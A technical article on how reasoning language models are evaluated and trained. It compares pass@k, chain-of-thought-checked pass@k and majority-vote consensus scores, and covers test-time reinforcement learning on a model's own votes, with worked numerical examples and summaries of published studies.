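A real model doesn't guess uniformly, so its expected score from guessing can be higher or lower than this. If only a tenth of its samples end in a random guess and the rest give the same wrong answer, its expected pass@1024 on that problem is about 10%. But if it can narrow the answer to 100 equally likely candidates and guesses among them, its expected pass@1024 is over 99.9%.

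Guessing can also distort the comparison between two models. On a problem that neither model can solve, the base model's guesses might be spread evenly over all the possible integers, while the trained model always gives one of the same five wrong answers. The expected pass@1024 would then be 64% for the base model and 0 for the trained one. Because training tends to make answers less varied, lucky guesses may well favor base models.

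Yue and colleagues acknowledge that guessing becomes a bigger problem as k grows. They add that random sampling of tokens would eventually produce a correct solution if k were astronomically large, but they consider 1,024 samples well within practical limits. This reasonably answers the concern that a model could produce an entire solution by chance, but 1,024 tries are still plenty for guessing a three-digit answer.

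Their better replies are empirical. They found the same trend in coding, where a program must pass a whole set of tests and a lucky guess is very unlikely to work. They also tried to remove the easily guessed AIME problems by having the 7B base model answer without any reasoning, then dropping each problem it sometimes got right, but less than about 5% of the time. On the remaining 18 problems, the curves looked much the same as before.

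Finally, they took the problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its samples and read every solution with a correct final answer. On GSM8K, each model had 25 such problems. The base model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of its problems, and the trained model for 23. On the filtered AIME set, the base model had valid reasoning for five of six problems, excluding a seventh that the team found ambiguous, and the trained model for four of six. The base model's correct answers clearly weren't all luck, but the AIME counts are too small to show which model could solve more.

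Judging the reasoning is also difficult. One solution that Yue and colleagues present as correct reasoning by the base model is to a problem about a town's 900 residents. The model chooses a valid equation but adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924, when the sum is 2,024. It then treats 437 plus 468 as 805, when the sum is 905. The two mistakes cancel, and the model reaches the correct answer, 73. The solution is much better than a guess, but a strict grader would reject it.

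### Requiring sound reasoning as well

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, modified pass@k to deal with lucky answers. Their version, CoT-Pass@K, counts a sample only if both its final answer and its chain of thought, the reasoning written before the answer, are correct. It uses the formula from the Codex paper, except that c is the number of samples that pass both tests. In the earlier problem, three of the eight samples had correct answers. If only one of those three has sound reasoning, pass@2 is still 0.643, but CoT-Pass@2 is 1 − 21/28, or 0.25.

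Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B on five benchmarks. Under ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained model and sometimes overtook it, as Yue and colleagues also found. Under CoT-Pass@K, the trained model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The lead was especially large on AIME 2025, which was released after the base model's training data ended.

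The other three benchmarks gave less support. On MATH-500 and AMC23, the advantage was less apparent because the base model could solve the problems properly in a few tries. On Minerva, the trained model showed no improvement. Wen and colleagues suggest that its training on math problems with integer answers did not carry over to physics questions and free-form answers. The paper's abstract describes a benefit "for all values of K," but the clear evidence comes from the two AIME tests and one pair of models.

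There were too many solutions to read by hand, so the team used another language model, the eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, as a judge. It checked each chain several times, and the researchers calculated the score in three ways, accepting a chain if any check approved it, if most did, or if all did. They also read the judge's verdicts on some of the hardest problems and considered it fairly reliable.

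Even a low error rate in the judge can matter when one accepted sample is enough. Suppose a base model reaches the right answer to a problem 20 times by luck, and the judge wrongly approves 5% of flawed solutions. If the judge's errors are independent, it will approve at least one of the 20 with probability 64%. Requiring every check to agree reduces this risk but makes the judge more likely to reject valid work. The judge might also be harsher on a base model's untidy solutions than on a trained model's neat ones, which would lower the base model's score relative to the trained model's.

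The hand counts by Yue and colleagues are a small version of CoT-Pass@K with people as judges, and in them the base model was level with the trained model or slightly ahead. Wen and colleagues found the trained model well ahead. The two groups used different model sizes, training methods and standards of correctness, so each result could hold in its own setting. A more direct test would have the same people grade solutions from both pairs of models without knowing which model wrote each one.

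Wen and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect better reasoning from a reward that checks only the answer. Let α be the chance of a correct answer when the reasoning is correct, β the chance when it is flawed, and q the share of samples with correct reasoning. If α is greater than β and the group of samples is large, GRPO gives the two kinds of sample these average advantages, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards:

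- correct reasoning: (1 − q)(α − β)/σ
- flawed reasoning: −q(α − β)/σ

The first average is positive and the second is negative, so training makes correct reasoning more common. If α is 0.9, β is 0.1 and q is 0.2, the averages are about 1.46 and −0.36. Wen and colleagues accept that α may not always exceed β, and that training could reinforce bad reasoning when it doesn't. They also accept that the theorem doesn't guarantee better results on new problems.

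The theorem is also consistent with the sharpening view, because it describes how sound reasoning spreads once some samples contain it. If q is zero, GRPO has no correct reasoning to reinforce. Training also removes flawed reasoning slowly. When the team repeated the DAPO training, the model soon got most of the easier training questions right almost every time, but a substantial share of its correct answers still rested on flawed reasoning.

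### Curves without a crossover

Some teams report that the trained model stays ahead as k grows. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a 7B NVIDIA model. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a large set of solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, then applied reinforcement learning in several stages, first on math, then on code and finally on math again. Reinforcement learning raised the fine-tuned model's avg@64 on AIME 2025 from 48.4% to 64.8%. The team calculated pass@k on AIME from 256 samples per problem.

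The trained model had higher pass@k on math and coding benchmarks from k = 8 to k = 128. On AIME 2025, which has 30 problems, its lead shrank from 8.3 points (about two and a half problems) at k = 8 to 1.2 points (about a third of a problem) at k = 128. Liu and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the small range of possible answers. On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of coding problems, the lead was still 5 points at k = 128.

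Their explanation is plausible, since guessing becomes more useful over the same range of k. But they did not check the models' reasoning, and the gap could shrink without guessing. If two models can solve nearly the same problems but one is more reliable, their pass@k scores will converge as k grows even if neither guesses. The coding result is harder to dismiss. On each of two versions of LiveCodeBench, the trained model solved more than ten additional problems, including some that the fine-tuned model had failed in all 128 attempts.

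The coding results also conflict with those of Yue and colleagues, who found that base models caught up on coding as well. One possible reason is that NVIDIA compared its trained model with a version already fine-tuned on R1's solutions, whereas Yue and colleagues began their math experiments with pretrained models. However, one of their coding comparisons, of DeepCoder-14B, also began with a model that had learned from R1, and they describe the same general trend there. Differences in training data and training length remain possible explanations.

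*ProRL* (2025), by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, claims in its subtitle that prolonged reinforcement learning "expands reasoning boundaries." According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL team found new reasoning patterns after training but also acknowledged a loss in capacity as measured by pass@k. The team speculated that earlier experiments had covered a single subject, such as math, and had stopped before the models began to explore. Pass@256 was still falling at the end of the 450-step run by Yue and colleagues, so if the ProRL team is right, longer or broader training would have to reverse that trend. Yue and colleagues leave open whether more training could eventually take a model past its base model.

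### Training for pass@k directly

If ordinary RLVR improves pass@1 because it rewards pass@1, a different reward might improve pass@k. Chen, Qin and colleagues tested this in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025). In the simplest version of their method, the model writes a batch of samples for one problem, and the software divides them into groups of k. A group earns a reward of 1 if any of its samples is correct, and every sample in the group gets credit for it. A wrong sample can therefore be rewarded when another in its group is correct, which leaves the model freer to try approaches that often fail.

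This version needs many samples and depends on how the software happens to form the groups. The researchers therefore worked out the average over every possible group. With N samples, of which c are correct, the average group reward, R, is the same as the Codex estimate of pass@k. Each correct sample gets an advantage of (1 − R)/√(R(1 − R)), and each wrong sample gets

(1 − R − C(N−c−1, k−1) / C(N−1, k−1)) / √(R(1 − R))

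The last fraction in the numerator is the chance that the other k − 1 members of a wrong sample's group are wrong too.

The new reward shifts weight toward harder problems. With 32 samples and k = 8, if half of the samples are correct, a group of eight almost always contains a success. There is little left to gain, so each correct sample has an advantage of only 0.035. If two of the 32 are correct, the advantage of each is 1.12, or 32 times as large. Under ordinary GRPO, the corresponding advantages are 1 and 3.87, a ratio of about four.

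Chen and colleagues tried the method on several models. The table shows pass@1 and pass@k in percent, averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the easy and hard parts of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. Both scores come from eight samples per problem.

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.1 / 10.8 | 12.6 / 35.1 | 24.6 / 54.9 |
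| Ordinary RLVR | 5.1 / 10.9 | 21.2 / 48.7 | 28.8 / 57.6 |
| Pass@k training | 5.0 / 15.4 | 20.9 / 52.9 | 29.0 / 60.9 |
| Pass@k training, then ordinary RLVR | 5.5 / 14.0 | 24.2 / 52.2 | 31.4 / 58.6 |

Pass@k training raised pass@k by three to five points more than ordinary RLVR did, with almost no difference in pass@1. Adding ordinary RLVR afterward gave all three models their best pass@1 but reversed some of the gain in pass@k. Chen and colleagues argue that the first stage encourages the model to explore and the second makes it more reliable at using what it has found. The extra round of training may also account for some of the improvement.

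Rewarding wrong answers at random did not have the same benefit. When the team flipped the rewards for 10%, 30% or 50% of wrong samples on a separate task, both pass@1 and pass@k got worse, and they fell further as more rewards were flipped. On maze problems, pass@k training made the model's wrong answers more varied, but ordinary RLVR did not.

More varied wrong answers can be a sign of useful exploration, but they also raise the chance of a correct guess. With eight samples this hardly matters on AIME, since even eight different random guesses have only a 0.8% chance of including the right answer. But with so few samples, the experiment can't show whether pass@k training enabled the model to solve new problems or made rare solutions common enough to appear in eight tries.

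## The case for majority consensus

Majority voting selects an answer without an answer key, so supporters of cons@k treat it as a measure of what a model can deliver to a user who has plenty of computing power but can't tell which sample is right. Evaluators need the key only to grade the winning answer.

Pass@k can describe real use on tasks that come with a checker. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's post introducing the reasoning model o1, gives an example from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. With 50 submissions allowed per problem, a version of o1 scored 213 points, compared with an average of 156 if it had chosen its submissions at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, enough for a gold medal, without any method for choosing among them. A user with a competition math problem usually has no such checker.

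### Finding an answer and choosing it

Google's Minerva models from 2022 show how far apart pass@k and cons@k can be. Google made them by training its PaLM models further on math web pages and scientific papers. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* reports these scores for the 62-billion-parameter version on MATH:

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One greedy answer | 27.6% |
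| Most frequent answer among 256 samples | 43.4% |
| Any correct answer among 256 samples | 84.5% |

On about 2,050 of the 5,000 test problems, at least one sample ended in the correct answer but a different answer won the vote.

The Minerva team inspected samples from problems where a single correct answer had lost the vote, and estimated that 30% had the right answer but wrong or incomplete reasoning. After removing these false positives, the team estimated pass@256 at more than 68%, still about 25 points above the voting score.

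The team used single answers and majority voting as its main scores partly because lucky guesses almost never win a vote among 256 samples. Flawed reasoning can still win the vote if it repeatedly produces the right number. Among the 62B model's correct greedy answers, an estimated 8% were false positives overall, and 30% were at the highest difficulty level.

A correct answer can win a majority vote even if no single solution is very likely. The vote depends on the answer's total probability, which *Inference Scaling Laws* defines as the sum over every line of reasoning that leads to it. Voting raised the score of the smallest Minerva model (8B) from 14.1% to 25.4%, close to the 62B model's score with one greedy answer, but this took 256 samples per problem.

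### Reasoning models on AIME 2024

OpenAI and DeepSeek reported consensus scores for their early reasoning models. The table combines figures from OpenAI's post and the January 2025 version of *DeepSeek-R1*. GPT-4o was OpenAI's earlier general-purpose model.

| Model | pass@1 | cons@64 | Gain from voting, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% | 4.1 |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% | 12.1 |
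| o1-mini | 63.6% | 80.0% | 16.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 71.0% | 86.7% | 15.7 |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% | 8.9 |

Voting added least to GPT-4o, whose most frequent answer was wrong on most of the problems. The later version of DeepSeek's paper raises R1-Zero's average score to 77.9% but leaves its majority-vote score at 86.7%. This reduces the gain from voting to 8.8 points and puts R1-Zero ahead of o1 on both scores.

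Methods other than voting can also choose an answer without an answer key. When OpenAI used a learned scoring function to rank 1,000 samples from o1, the score rose to 93%, about ten points above the 64-sample vote. The extra samples may account for some of the difference, though voting usually levels off well before 1,000. In the Minerva experiments, picking the sample with the highest probability under the model scored significantly lower than voting. Cons@k therefore measures the performance of one simple selection method, and a better method may score higher on the same samples.

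These results are now mostly of historical interest. OpenAI has retired o1-preview from its API and lists o1 as deprecated. *Grok 4 Various Things* reports launch claims that Grok 4, a later model from xAI, scored 100% on AIME 2025 and the runner-up scored 98.4%. *Grok-3 mini*, a page in Epoch AI's model database, lists a best score of 100% on a set of mock AIME exams. When a model's single answers are nearly always right, voting can improve its accuracy by almost nothing.

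### Comparing a vote with a single answer

The AIME 2024 table also shows how comparing different metrics can mislead. R1-Zero and o1 each have a consensus score 12.3 points above the other's single-sample score, so a lab could make either model look far better by choosing which scores to compare. On matching metrics, o1 was 3.4 points ahead on single samples, while R1-Zero was ahead by one problem out of 30 on consensus.

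A comparison of this kind caused a public dispute in February 2025. xAI's launch announcement, *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), reported a score of 93.3% on AIME 2025 for Grok 3 (Think) and stated that it used cons@64. According to Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy*, an OpenAI employee pointed out on X that xAI was comparing its consensus scores with an 86.6% for OpenAI's o3-mini (high). The o3-mini score came from single answers, and on single answers both Grok 3 (77.3%) and the smaller Grok 3 mini (82%) scored lower.

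A fair comparison of consensus scores would also have needed a 64-vote score for o3-mini. Voting raised Grok 3 mini's score by 8.8 points, to 90.8%. The same increase would have taken o3-mini to 95.4%, above both Grok models, but Grok 3 mini's gain doesn't establish what o3-mini would have scored.

OpenAI had also put consensus scores in its o1 chart, but it used solid bars for single answers and shaded regions for the vote, so readers could compare scores of the same kind. The complaint about xAI's chart doesn't show that o3-mini was the better model overall. *Grok 3 Scales Up*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Grok 3 mini beat o3-mini (high) on AIME 2024 and two other benchmarks in its usual mode, without the extra computing.

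### When the samples agree on a wrong answer

The main weakness of voting is that samples from one model can share the same mistake. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a problem 40% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise. A majority vote is then right 32% of the time with five samples and only about 5% of the time with 65. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates this kind of error, which more votes can't correct, from error caused by happening to draw an unrepresentative set of samples.

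Voting can therefore lower a benchmark score. On the biology questions in GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science benchmark, o1 scored 69.2% with single answers and 68.4% with 64 votes. The difference is small, but the 63 extra samples per question did not improve the score.

Zhang and colleagues analyzed public GPT-4.1 data with 50 votes per run and found that the consensus was wrong in 42% to 60% of runs across four sets of GPQA results. They then simulated votes in which every question had the same success rate, equal to the model's average. The simulated consensus was wrong at most 0.6% of the time in three of the sets and 8.8% in the fourth. These error rates were too low because real questions vary in difficulty, and the simulation used only the average.

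The team also tested how much of the agreement on wrong answers came from the model's preference for particular answers to each question. It estimated those preferences from other runs and used them to simulate independent votes. For GPT-4.1, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement measured in wrong runs on GPQA, and 59% to 78% on AIME. GPT-4.1's wrong votes on AIME therefore agreed more than independent draws would predict. For five open-weight models, the simulation reproduced nearly all of the agreement on both benchmarks. The samples from GPT-4.1 and the open models came from different testing procedures, which may explain the difference in results.

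Zhang and colleagues call agreement "graded evidence, not certification." In their tests, it scored between 0.61 and 0.85 at separating right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Votes tied in 7.5% of runs on AIME and 0.8% on GPQA.

Small pluralities are especially unreliable. *RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2025) drew 64 samples per problem from two small base models on a large collection of math problems. The winning answer's accuracy fell sharply when few samples agreed on it, and there was a large gap between the vote's accuracy and pass@64. Cons@64 hides this difference because a correct answer that wins with five votes scores the same as one that wins with 60. Reporting the winner's share of the votes would help readers spot weak wins, but not confident mistakes, since a wrong answer with 60 votes looks as reliable as a right one.

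Cons@k is still a valid score because a wrong consensus earns zero. A wrong consensus is a more serious problem when researchers use agreement in place of the answer key, as some training methods do.

### Training a model on its own votes

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains a model on questions without known answers. The model writes a group of samples for each question, and the software treats the most frequent answer as correct. Samples with that answer get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. Training then proceeds as in RLVR.

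TTRL can improve accuracy. Yu and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on about 14,000 math problems. The model's average score on MATH-500 rose from 68.0% to 76.3%, although training on the true answers raised it to 85.0%. On AIME 2025, TTRL raised the average only from 7.9% to 8.3%.

The reward also makes an early lead grow. Suppose eight samples give answer A four votes, answer B three and answer C one. The simplest version of the update changes A's logit (the raw score that determines its probability) by +0.25, B's by −0.1875 and C's by −0.0625, each multiplied by the step size. A then becomes more likely to win the next vote and be rewarded again. If one vote had gone from A to B, the changes to A and B would have been swapped, whether or not either answer was correct.

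Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, worked out the odds when two answers start close together. If each answer has its own separate logit and the steps are small, the chance that the initial runner-up ends up as the model's settled answer is approximately

1 − Φ(g / (s√η))

Here g is the initial gap between the two logits, η is the step size, s measures the noise from random votes, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In one simulated example, the runner-up won 30% of the time. By this formula, quadrupling the step size would raise that to about 40%, because noise in the early votes would matter more.

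In a real network, the answers share parameters, so a change to one answer's logit also shifts the others. Hwang and colleagues adjusted their predictions for this and tested them on three models with multiple-choice questions. They considered a question decided once one answer reached 95% probability. In the question sets they trained on for 300 steps, none of the 1,792 decided questions later switched to another answer. On hard questions, the winning answer was often wrong. The experiments used single-token answers with no written reasoning, so the exact odds may not carry over to long math solutions.

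Longer training can also undo the gains in accuracy. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared voting rewards with other rewards based on a model's own confidence, and found that the methods improved accuracy at first, then made it worse. Its theoretical analysis suggests that this happens because these rewards strengthen the preferences the model started with, which helps only when its preferred answers tend to be correct. The timing of the collapse depended mainly on the starting model, not on engineering choices.

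Training on small datasets avoided the collapse, even when the model's initial majority answers were all wrong. He et al. found that training on incorrect votes could still improve reasoning. Shao et al. similarly improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance on MATH-500 by rewarding it for wrong majority answers. An improvement after training on votes therefore doesn't show that the votes were right.

To limit the damage from bad votes, RESTRAIN gives some weight to answers other than the most frequent one, penalizes every sample when too few agree, and reduces the influence of questions on which the untrained model was inconsistent. Trained this way on the same 14,000 problems without an answer key, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 83.0% on MATH-500 and 17.9% on AIME 2025. The paper's abstract also reports a gain of up to 140.7% on AIME 2025, but this is a relative gain over TTRL for a different model. That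 model scored 6.5% with RESTRAIN and 2.7% with TTRL, a difference of about one problem out of 30.

Because voting rewards push samples toward the same answer, greater agreement after training is not evidence of better reasoning. Suppose that on each of two problems, 40% of samples initially give the most common answer and 30% give the runner-up. The most common answer is correct on the first problem, and the runner-up is correct on the second. If training makes nearly all samples give the initially most common answer, agreement rises from 40% to nearly 100% on both problems, and a researcher without the answer key would see the same increase on each. But accuracy rises from 40% to nearly 100% on the first problem and falls from 30% to nearly zero on the second.

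## Why average accuracy and consensus accuracy can move in opposite directions

In that two-problem example, average accuracy rises from 35% to nearly 50%, but a vote among many samples gets one of the two problems right both before and after training. Training can raise average accuracy without changing consensus accuracy, and on a larger benchmark it can raise one and lower the other.

### The condition for winning the vote

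Average accuracy is the mean of p, the per-problem success rate, but consensus accuracy also depends on the wrong answers. Let w be the probability of the most likely wrong answer to a problem. At large k, cons@k is the share of problems on which p is greater than w. *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) classifies a problem as difficult when w − p is positive and easy when it is negative.

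Many changes in p don't change which answer is most common. If p rises from 0.45 to 0.95 on a problem where the correct answer already leads, the average gains 50 points on that problem and the large-k consensus gains nothing. If p rises from 0.34 to 0.36 while a wrong answer stays at 0.35, the average gains two points and the large-k consensus goes from 0 to 1, though it would take thousands of samples for such a narrow lead to decide the vote reliably.

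The consensus can also change while p stays the same. As in the earlier eight-sample example, wrong samples that were spread over several answers can shift to a single answer, which then gets more votes than the correct one. This can't happen under a strict-majority rule, where the result doesn't depend on how the wrong answers are distributed.

### Two ten-problem benchmarks

Suppose a benchmark has ten problems. Before training, a model answers five of them correctly with probability p = 0.40, and its wrong answers to those five are scattered. On the other five, p is 0.10, and the model gives the same wrong answer with probability 0.50. Average accuracy is 25%. The correct answer is the most common one on only the first five problems, so consensus accuracy at large k is 50%.

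After training, three of the first five problems have p = 0.90. On the other two, p has fallen to 0.30, and a single wrong answer now has probability 0.60. On the second five, p has more than tripled, to 0.35, but the probability of the most common wrong answer has also risen, to 0.55. Average accuracy has doubled to 50.5%. Consensus accuracy has dropped to 30% because the correct answer is the most common one on only three problems.

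The reverse can happen on another ten problems. Before training, the model always solves five of them, and on the other five p is 0.30 and one wrong answer has probability 0.60. After training, p is 0.70 on the first five and 0.40 on the second five, and no wrong answer has a probability above 0.20. Average accuracy falls from 65% to 55%, while consensus accuracy rises from 50% to 100%.

The table adds the expected scores at k = 8, assuming that scattered wrong answers never match each other and that ties split evenly.

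| Score | First benchmark | Second benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 25% → 50.5% | 65% → 55% |
| pass@8 | 77.6% → 97.3% | 97.1% → 99.2% |
| cons@8, plurality | 47.7% → 47.3% | 59.0% → 95.2% |
| cons@k, plurality, very large k | 50% → 30% | 50% → 100% |
| cons@k, strict majority, very large k | 0% → 30% | 50% → 50% |

On the first benchmark, consensus accuracy would show almost no change with eight samples per problem. When the correct answer has a probability of 0.35 and the wrong answer 0.55, the correct answer still wins a fair number of eight-sample votes by luck. It rarely wins with 64 samples, and the trained model's expected consensus accuracy is then about 32%.

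The change in consensus accuracy depends just as much on the voting rule. Under strict majority, the first benchmark's consensus accuracy rises along with the average, because none of the problems had p above one half before training. Two labs using different voting rules on the same samples could therefore report opposite changes in "cons@k" without either making a mistake.

### How strongly each score responds to a change in p

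Suppose training can raise p slightly on one problem. The expected avg@k rises by the same amount whether the problem is easy or hard. For pass@k, the response is the derivative of 1 − (1−p)^k:

k(1−p)^(k−1)

This is largest when p is near zero and almost vanishes once the model is likely to succeed at least once in k tries.

For cons@k there is no exact formula in p alone, since the number of votes needed to win depends on the wrong answers. Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, approximate it by fixing the number of votes needed. If that number is h, the response is

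k · C(k−1, h−1) · p^(h−1) · (1−p)^(k−h)

Apart from the factor k, this is the probability that exactly h − 1 of the other k − 1 samples are correct, so that one more correct sample decides the vote. Setting h to 1 gives the formula for pass@k, where a single correct sample is enough. The response peaks at p = (h−1)/(k−1).

With nine samples on a problem that has only two possible answers, five votes win. The table shows how many points each score gains when p rises by one percentage point.

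| p | avg@9 | pass@9 | cons@9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.87 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.52 | 1.23 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.04 | 2.46 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.001 | 1.23 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.000 | 0.04 |

Consensus accuracy on a problem is most sensitive to per-sample accuracy when per-sample accuracy is 0.5, where the correct answer and a single competing wrong answer are equally likely. With more samples, this peak in sensitivity becomes taller and narrower. With 65 samples and 33 votes needed to win, a small change in per-sample accuracy near 0.5 changes consensus accuracy by about 6.5 times as much. If wrong answers are scattered and three votes out of nine usually win, sensitivity peaks at 0.25 instead.

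Ordinary reinforcement learning optimizes average accuracy, so it doesn't concentrate on problems where the vote is nearly tied. Ousherovitch and Tewari give the example of a correct answer with probability 0.35 whose strongest rival has probability 0.10. The correct answer will probably win the vote already, but standard training keeps pushing its probability toward 1, producing what they call a landslide victory. The extra probability still helps someone who reads a single answer, so whether it is wasted depends on how people use the model.

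Their method multiplies each sample's advantage in GRPO by one of these formulas, depending on how the model will be used. The software estimates h from the batch of samples when the model will be used with majority voting. The formula treats the wrong answers as fixed, so it leaves out cases where p stays the same but the vote is lost because the wrong answers converge. Ousherovitch and Tewari acknowledge the missing terms and argue that they are small enough to ignore in training. These terms can still be decisive for interpreting a change in scores.

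*Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Zheng et al., 2025) reaches a similar result by a different method. It credits each sample with the group's score minus what that score would have been without the sample. Under pass@k, a sample earns credit only if it is the only correct one in the group. Under majority voting, samples earn credit only if their answer leads by exactly one vote. If an answer leads by two or more, removing any one sample doesn't change the result, so the group provides no training signal.

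For pass@k, Tang and colleagues expect the most learning when p is around 1/k. An increase in p would raise pass@k most near p = 0, but a model that almost never solves a problem rarely produces a correct sample to learn from. The probability of exactly one correct sample among k is kp(1−p)^(k−1), which peaks at p = 1/k.

The choice of objective made a large difference on programming problems. Tang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B on CodeContests, a set of competition problems, and tested it on the validation set. Training for the average gave 24.6% on pass@1 and 38.1% on pass@100, while training for pass@8 gave 21.7% and 54.9%.

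Average and consensus accuracy did not conflict in the same way on math. When an 8B Llama 3 model was trained on MATH with groups of four samples, rewarding the majority vote seemed to give better results for both average accuracy and cons@4 on the training problems. With the 70B model, cons@4 and pass@4 were already around 90% on the training problems, so few groups were close enough to a tie to provide a signal. Raising p, the probability that a sample is correct, helps both scores on a problem near a tie. The scores move in opposite directions only when p rises on some problems while the correct answer loses its lead in the vote on others.

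### When more votes lower the score

Consensus can also rise and then fall as k grows, without any change to the model. Suppose that each problem has two possible answers, that p is 0.8 on 60% of the problems, and that p is 0.45 on the other 40%. With many samples, the vote gets the first group right and the second group wrong, which gives a score of 60%. But the score takes a roundabout path to get there:

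| Samples in the vote | Expected cons@k |
|---|---|
| 1 | 66.0% |
| 3 | 70.8% |
| 11 | 74.0% |
| 101 | 66.2% |
| Very many | 60.0% |

A few votes are enough to settle the easy problems, but the hard ones are close to a tie and need many more. Up to 11 samples, the gains on easy problems outweigh the losses on hard ones. At 101 samples, the vote is hardly more accurate than a single answer.

Chen and colleagues analyzed this two-group case for odd numbers of votes. If a is the share of easy problems, p₁ the success rate on them and p₂ the rate on the hard ones, the score peaks at about

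k = 2 · log[ (a/(1−a)) · (2p₁−1)/(1−2p₂) ] / log[ p₂(1−p₂) / (p₁(1−p₁)) ]

For the example, this gives about 10. Accuracy rises and then falls only if p₁ + p₂ is greater than 1, meaning that the easy problems are further from a tie than the hard ones, and there are enough easy problems for the first few votes to help. The theorem as printed in the paper reverses the condition on the share of easy problems and would predict a steady rise here, but its formula for the peak agrees with the table.

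Chen and colleagues then tested GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice questions, averaging over 1,000 runs. On high school physics questions, accuracy rose at first and then declined as the number of votes increased. Accuracy kept rising on the easy questions and kept falling on the hard ones, as the theory predicts.

This pattern is not universal. Ouyang and colleagues found that majority-vote accuracy rose steadily with k on six math benchmarks. One likely reason for the difference is that a multiple-choice question offers only a few wrong answers, so errors concentrate on the same ones more easily than when the answer can be any number. The values of k tested on the math benchmarks may also have been too small to show a decline.

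Di, Ji and colleagues (2025) prove in *Best-of-Majority* that on some problems, majority voting keeps a constant error however many samples it uses. This holds even if each vote is weighted by an accurate score for its answer, because a sufficiently common wrong answer can outweigh a rare correct one.

Comparing a base model with a trained model at a single value of k may not show whether training raises or lowers consensus accuracy at other values. The mix of easy and hard problems can differ between the two models, so their consensus curves can peak at different values of k and cross.

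### Training on true answers and on votes

Measurements in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) show how differently average and consensus accuracy can respond to the same training. The study examined why majority-vote rewards, the kind TTRL uses, often work nearly as well as true answers even though the majority is so often wrong.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on DeepScaleR, a collection of about 29,000 math problems. One run rewarded the true answer, and the other rewarded the most frequent answer in each group of 16 samples. At each step, both runs used the same 256 problems, so only the reward differed. After 20 steps, they tested the models on MATH-500 with 64 samples per problem. The first column below shows the gain in single-sample accuracy, which they call maj@1. This equals the gain in average accuracy.

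| Reward | Gain in maj@1, in points | Gain in maj@64, in points | Final maj@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | +26.2 | +9.9 | 84.5% |
| Majority vote | +23.7 | +2.6 | 77.2% |

The base model's accuracy by majority vote over 64 samples (maj@64) was 74.7%. Training on votes achieved about 90% of the gain from training on true answers when measured by average accuracy, but about a quarter when measured by maj@64. In both runs, most of the improvement came from single answers matching the majority vote more often on problems where the base model's vote was already correct.

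Formatting may explain part of the gap between average and consensus accuracy. An answer that the software can't parse lowers the average but is left out of the consensus vote. On the training problems, the share of parseable answers in the true-answer run rose from 67% at the first step to 84% at the eighth, then fell to 75% at step 20.

The voting run's results on the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500 show the changes in the lead. Average accuracy doubled, from 18.5% to 37.4%, while maj@64 rose from 50.3% to 58.5%. Before training, the majority was wrong on 66 problems and right on 68. Training corrected the majority on 13 of the 66 and made it wrong on three of the 68. Some of these changes would have happened without training, since a new set of samples can change a close vote. To estimate how many, two halves of the trained model's samples were compared. About 7% of the wrong majorities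 in one half were right in the other, whereas training corrected 20% of the wrong majorities.

Almost none of these 134 problems were in the training set, so the corrections must have come from practice on other problems. Wilson and colleagues attribute this to the model parameters that all problems share. In a batch of 64 or more, a problem's own samples accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong majority on one problem therefore has little effect on the model's answer to that problem. The outcome depends on whether the errors across the batch push the model in a common direction.

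A test of this compared the directions of the updates under different rewards, using the cosine between them (1 means the same direction, 0 unrelated and −1 opposite). After correction for noise from the choice of problems, the cosine between the expected vote update and the expected true-answer update was about 1 on all five models tested. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the cosine with the true-answer update was also about 1 when 20% of the true rewards were flipped at random, but it fell to 0.29 when the same share was flipped according to response length, which gave every problem the same kind of error.

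Even so, the two runs ended with different maj@64 scores. Vote rewards favor the leading answer even when it is wrong, which could make a wrong consensus harder to overturn. But this can't fully explain the gap in such a short run if a problem's own samples have so little influence. Doubling the batch size didn't close the gap. Wilson and colleagues found that errors from successive steps added up slightly faster than independent errors would, and they leave the cause of the gap open. The training results come from short runs on one Qwen model, so the sizes of the gains may not carry over to other models.

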